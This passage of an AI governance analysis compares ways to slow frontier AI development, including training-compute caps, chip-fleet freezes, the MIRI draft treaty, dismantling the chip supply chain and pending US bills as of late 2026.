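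For the safety share, the auditors would mostly check that companies had published the work. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from other research, since many projects are both. A company that used these chips to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and, by publishing, share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to the wrong kind of research, and raise it to 25% if the arrangement seemed to work.

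An advantage of these rules is that people can settle most disputes by checking a number. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises the alternative of letting companies proceed whenever they can convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve.

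The AI Futures Project also suggests a rule for AI-run research, which a training cap barely affects. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. The faster AI was improving, the further behind the frontier those models would be, so the rule would have the most effect when it was most needed. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should also expect it to be a fairly small burden. Auditors would have to be able to recognise AI research, but nobody would have to limit chips.

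### Why chips are easier to count

A developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it up or describing part of it as work for customers. Chips should be easier to track, because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

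Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think the size and power use of a site with 100,000 H100e would reveal it, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In the five-year example, inspectors would not have to look for clusters that small, because even a site of 10,000 H100e could do only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about a seventeenth of the largest run permitted on the first day of the cap.

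Critics have called chip tracking a form of global surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it with US regulation of addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The rules in AI 2040's Plan A, the deal that holds back software while the chip fleet grows, would require the same of chip factories, large buyers and data centres. The essay's guess is that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden.

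An inspector enforcing a hardware cap would need much the same records that the US government already requires from chip makers. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the government began requiring them to identify their customers and their customers' customers, and to certify the physical security around the chips. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, and they don't limit the total number of chips.

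Limiting the fleet also gives the other parties more time to react to cheating. If, in the fifth year, a party with a tenth of the world's chips attempts a run 100 times the legal limit, it needs between 32 and 100 days under the training cap alone. With a frozen fleet, it needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and even a run ten times the limit takes 1,000 days. Freezing the fleet would also prevent the buildup of extra chips that might make an AI-run research explosion several times faster.

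Forethought also argues that restricting chips first is more flexible, which matters because nobody yet knows whether governments could find every covert project or would carry out a threat to destroy one another's data centres. Governments that start by restricting chips can allow more if they later decide that larger models are the safer route. If they instead let the fleet grow and then find that they can't control it, they have to destroy data centres and factories that people depend on. Forethought expects fierce resistance, pointing out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls when far less was at stake.

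The difference is probably smaller than Forethought suggests, because adding capacity also takes years. Another objection is that restricting chips pushes companies towards new methods, and a government can switch off a data centre but can't make people unlearn a method. That objection applies to the plan Forethought was criticising, which holds methods back while the number of chips grows. Under a cap on raw FLOP, though, companies look for better methods anyway, and having fewer chips for experiments would slow them down. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger for the five-year example than for the plan it was written about.

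### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, combines limits on training with control of chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that it used only methods from an approved list.

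Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, and owners would have to switch off any whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. One fairly simple way to prevent training is to connect the chips with cables that are too slow for it but fast enough for inference.

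The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limit on training. On the treaty's assumptions, which include 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore do small training runs without permission, and someone cheating with one hidden cluster of that size would make slow progress.

The treaty does not require a hardware cap. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one to a declared site. Article VI would let the United States and China limit yearly production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring the factories or preventing smuggling proved impossible.

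By this example's measure, the treaty would leave a very large overhang. The fleet at the end of 2025 could support a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50,000 times the treaty's limit, so the compute gap would be 4.7 orders of magnitude on the first day. A country that withdrew with 165,000 H100e could repeat a run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days. Lowering the limit on training widens the gap unless someone also removes chips. This is one reason the treaty relies so heavily on inspectors.

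Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips could give a country that broke the agreement a short path to superintelligence. If the world dismantled its chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and because they are optimistic about strong inspection backed by political will. The treaty is meant to last decades, so their choice depends heavily on inspection and political will staying strong for that long.

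### Plan A* and dismantling the supply chain

Others would rely on limiting the chip supply itself. Someone who worked on AI 2040 at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, described a variant called "Plan A*" in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. Governments would build far fewer data centres and let research continue, expecting heavy restrictions on compute to slow it substantially. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

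That estimate came without a calculation, and it depends heavily on what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. If software progress requires ever more experiments, as in the Whitfill model, decades seem possible, but if an intelligence explosion can happen on existing chips, Plan A* might fail soon after AI systems learn to do research.

Another commenter proposes going further and dismantling the supply chain. Governments would destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making them, and disperse the teams that know how to use them. If the agreement later collapsed, the commenter expects that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train frontier models again, during which they could negotiate a new agreement.

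The commenter mainly distrusts the alternative, in which regulators try to slow research. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics begin to suspect that the resulting model is smarter than it looks. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined out of concern that a floating data centre would harm fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, several other companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow research by more than a factor of two, and is more confident in governments' ability to control machines.

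The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, and that governments willing to adopt one might well be willing to adopt the other. A further reply was that people would gain much less from the extra years without capable AI to study or use, which seems to be the more serious difficulty.

Dismantling would also be expensive. The US government can take private property for public use if it pays the owner. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, buying the 16 million H100e at the start of the example would cost around $500 billion, not counting any factories. The actual price would probably be lower, since newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but the fleet has also more than doubled since then.

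### What users and the industry would lose

The most obvious drawback of a hardware cap is that people would have less access to AI services. In the example, the uncapped fleet grows 100- to 300-fold, mostly to serve customers. If the fleet were frozen while demand grew quickly, prices would rise or companies would ration access, and hospitals and schools would compete with advertisers for the same chips.

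Better software would make up some of the loss. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price per token of AI output falls 98% a year, while the price of computing power falls only 30%. Most of the saving must therefore come from more efficient models and software. A hardware cap would still allow these improvements, but the saving would probably shrink with fewer experiments.

A freeze would sharply reduce chip makers' sales. If chips last about five years, replacing those that wear out in a fleet of 16 million H100e would take 3.2 million H100e a year, a quarter of what the industry sold in 2025. The commenter who proposed dismantling expects that announcing even Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling would, because investors could not be sure that the initial pause would end. Capping both training and hardware might have a similar effect.

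Holding production at the 2025 level looks like a better compromise. It would remove about two thirds as much of the compute gap as a freeze, and users would still have five times as many H100e at the end of the five years. Chip makers would lose their growth but keep a business as large as in 2025.

Some people also want more chips for safety reasons, since Plan A relies on a large fleet to run big models with readable reasoning. With a small fleet, developers have more reason to choose compact designs that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read. Forethought considers this the main drawback of restricting chips, but replies that people will eventually have to learn to align such systems, and could use weaker AI systems with readable reasoning to help.

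This is a good argument against replacing a training cap with a hardware cap, but a weaker one against having both. The training cap already rules out most of the larger models. Adding a hardware cap would take away compute for letting permitted models reason longer and for having other models monitor them, which is a smaller loss.

### Hidden chips and leaked methods

A hidden project matters more when lawful projects are small. The AI Futures Project made this argument against dismantling, using the example of a secret site with 100,000 chips. That many H100e could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. In the fifth year of the training cap, that would be about 6% of what any company may do openly, so the secret project would be far behind. Under the MIRI treaty's fixed limit, the same run would be 300 times larger than any lawful one. The size of the lawful fleet also matters, because a hidden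 project competes with everyone else's experiments. The 100,000 chips would be 0.6% of a frozen fleet, but more than a third of what remained after governments destroyed 99% of it.

The commenter who favoured dismantling was not very worried about a secret project. Governments that had just blown up their own lithography machines would be afraid of AI, and would expect others to bomb any secret site they found. The commenter put the chance of espionage finding such a site above 70%. The hidden chips would wear out after about five years, with no new ones to replace them. Even a successful project would need factories and robots to turn a smarter AI into military power, and these would be conspicuous in a world that had no others. Under Plan A, a secret project could instead try to seize the huge lawful fleet.

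Another participant answered that each country would still gain an advantage by cheating, no matter how dangerous it thought AI was. The AI Futures Project has modelled covert sites and doesn't think the answer is obvious either way. The question matters less in the five-year example, because a freeze at 16 million H100e leaves lawful projects with far more chips than anyone is likely to hide.

Leaked methods are harder to contain, because a thief can copy a better algorithm in minutes and it lets everyone do more with the chips they have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who start by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would have to look for single chips within three years to get the same assurance. The treaty therefore also bans research on better methods, though its drafters call this "normally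 a bad idea".

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to think this estimate is too high. In the Gundlach analysis, training became about 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, but only 155 times more efficient for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. For those runs, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that gain came from one change, the switch to transformers. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, inspectors would have a little over four years before they had to look for single chips. These figures are rough, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind them can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

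If future methods also depend on scale, a training cap is more effective than people have assumed, and a research ban is less necessary. Larger runs would also make good methods easier to notice. Forethought notes that even a badly built transformer would look obviously better than its predecessor at the scale of 2026. This counts against AI 2040's plan to hold methods back while letting training runs grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Dependence on scale would also weaken the case for adding a hardware cap, because the limit on run size would already prevent developers from getting much of the benefit of new methods. The hardware cap would mainly reduce the number of experiments below that limit.

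A sudden discovery that works on very few chips would defeat every option here except perhaps a research ban. Some critics of Plan A expect such a discovery. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that these discoveries have been rare, which is true of the record so far. Ordinary devices would also be hard to use in place of AI chips. The largest training run over the internet so far has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

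Forethought suggests several ways to reduce leaks if governments restrict hardware. Lawful projects could improve their security and favour methods that only work with very many chips. They could also design their chips and software for each other, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on other chips.

### Law and politics in late 2026

US policy has mostly favoured building data centres. The government's plan of July 2025 called for building them faster, and Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) advised property and energy companies to prepare for quicker permits and possible federal grants and loans. But Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on data-centre construction, and many projects face local opposition. A moratorium that began now would probably let builders finish some of the sites they have started, and operators could still install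 newer chips at existing sites.

By September, Congress had dozens of AI bills, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. By their account, none of the three proposals would directly limit how many chips a company may own.

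The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the kind of cap in the example. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is clearly one of these inputs, so the wording seems to allow a limit on training runs, and perhaps on experiments. The wording would be much harder to apply to chips used only to serve customers, or to chip production.

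Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth reported in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the fleet would more than quadruple in that time. But the government could order a dangerous model halted almost at once. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), states could also adopt stronger rules, which might in principle include limits on data centres. The proposal has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and in November the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

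A rule reserving a minimum share of chips for outside customers could probably come sooner. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A government that wanted such a rule would already have auditors in place, although their job doesn't include checking how companies divide their chips.

The industry's political position may also be weakening. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over whether the company's chips were reaching China. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Forethought's example of Nvidia's lobbying power now looks a little less convincing than it did in July, though neither the attacks nor the poll result amounts to support for fewer data centres.

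People also disagree about how far a slowdown should go. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued instead for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating either Plan A, in which the fleet keeps growing, or the MIRI treaty, which lets governments limit chip production. So even people who want to stop quickly have not settled whether to restrict hardware.

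### When each option is the better choice

The choice depends mostly on how long the cap has to last, how it is likely to end, and how close AI systems are to doing research by themselves. A government acting alone can impose the first two options fairly easily, but limits on production need the cooperation of the few countries that make chips and chip-making machines.

| Option | Better choice if | Poor choice if |
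|---|---|---|
| Training cap alone | It will last only two or three years, the government can raise it in steps, or chip spending is levelling off anyway | It may end suddenly after many years of fleet growth |
| Minimum share for outside customers as well | One government has to act within months, and auditors can see inside the companies | The main worry is a breach or collapse, since the chips remain available |
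| Limit on new data centres as well | A country wants to restrain its own fleet but has no control over chip factories | Companies can easily build abroad, or the law exempts most projects under way |
| Limit on chip production as well | The cap should last five years or more, and the countries that make chips agree | A large producer stays outside the agreement |
| Frozen fleet as well | Sudden collapse is likely, or AI systems can nearly do research by themselves | Most progress comes from methods that need few experiments |
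| Removal of installed chips as well | Governments want a pause of decades and believe that even the present fleet is too dangerous | Inspectors can't find hidden chips, or the pause is likely to be short |
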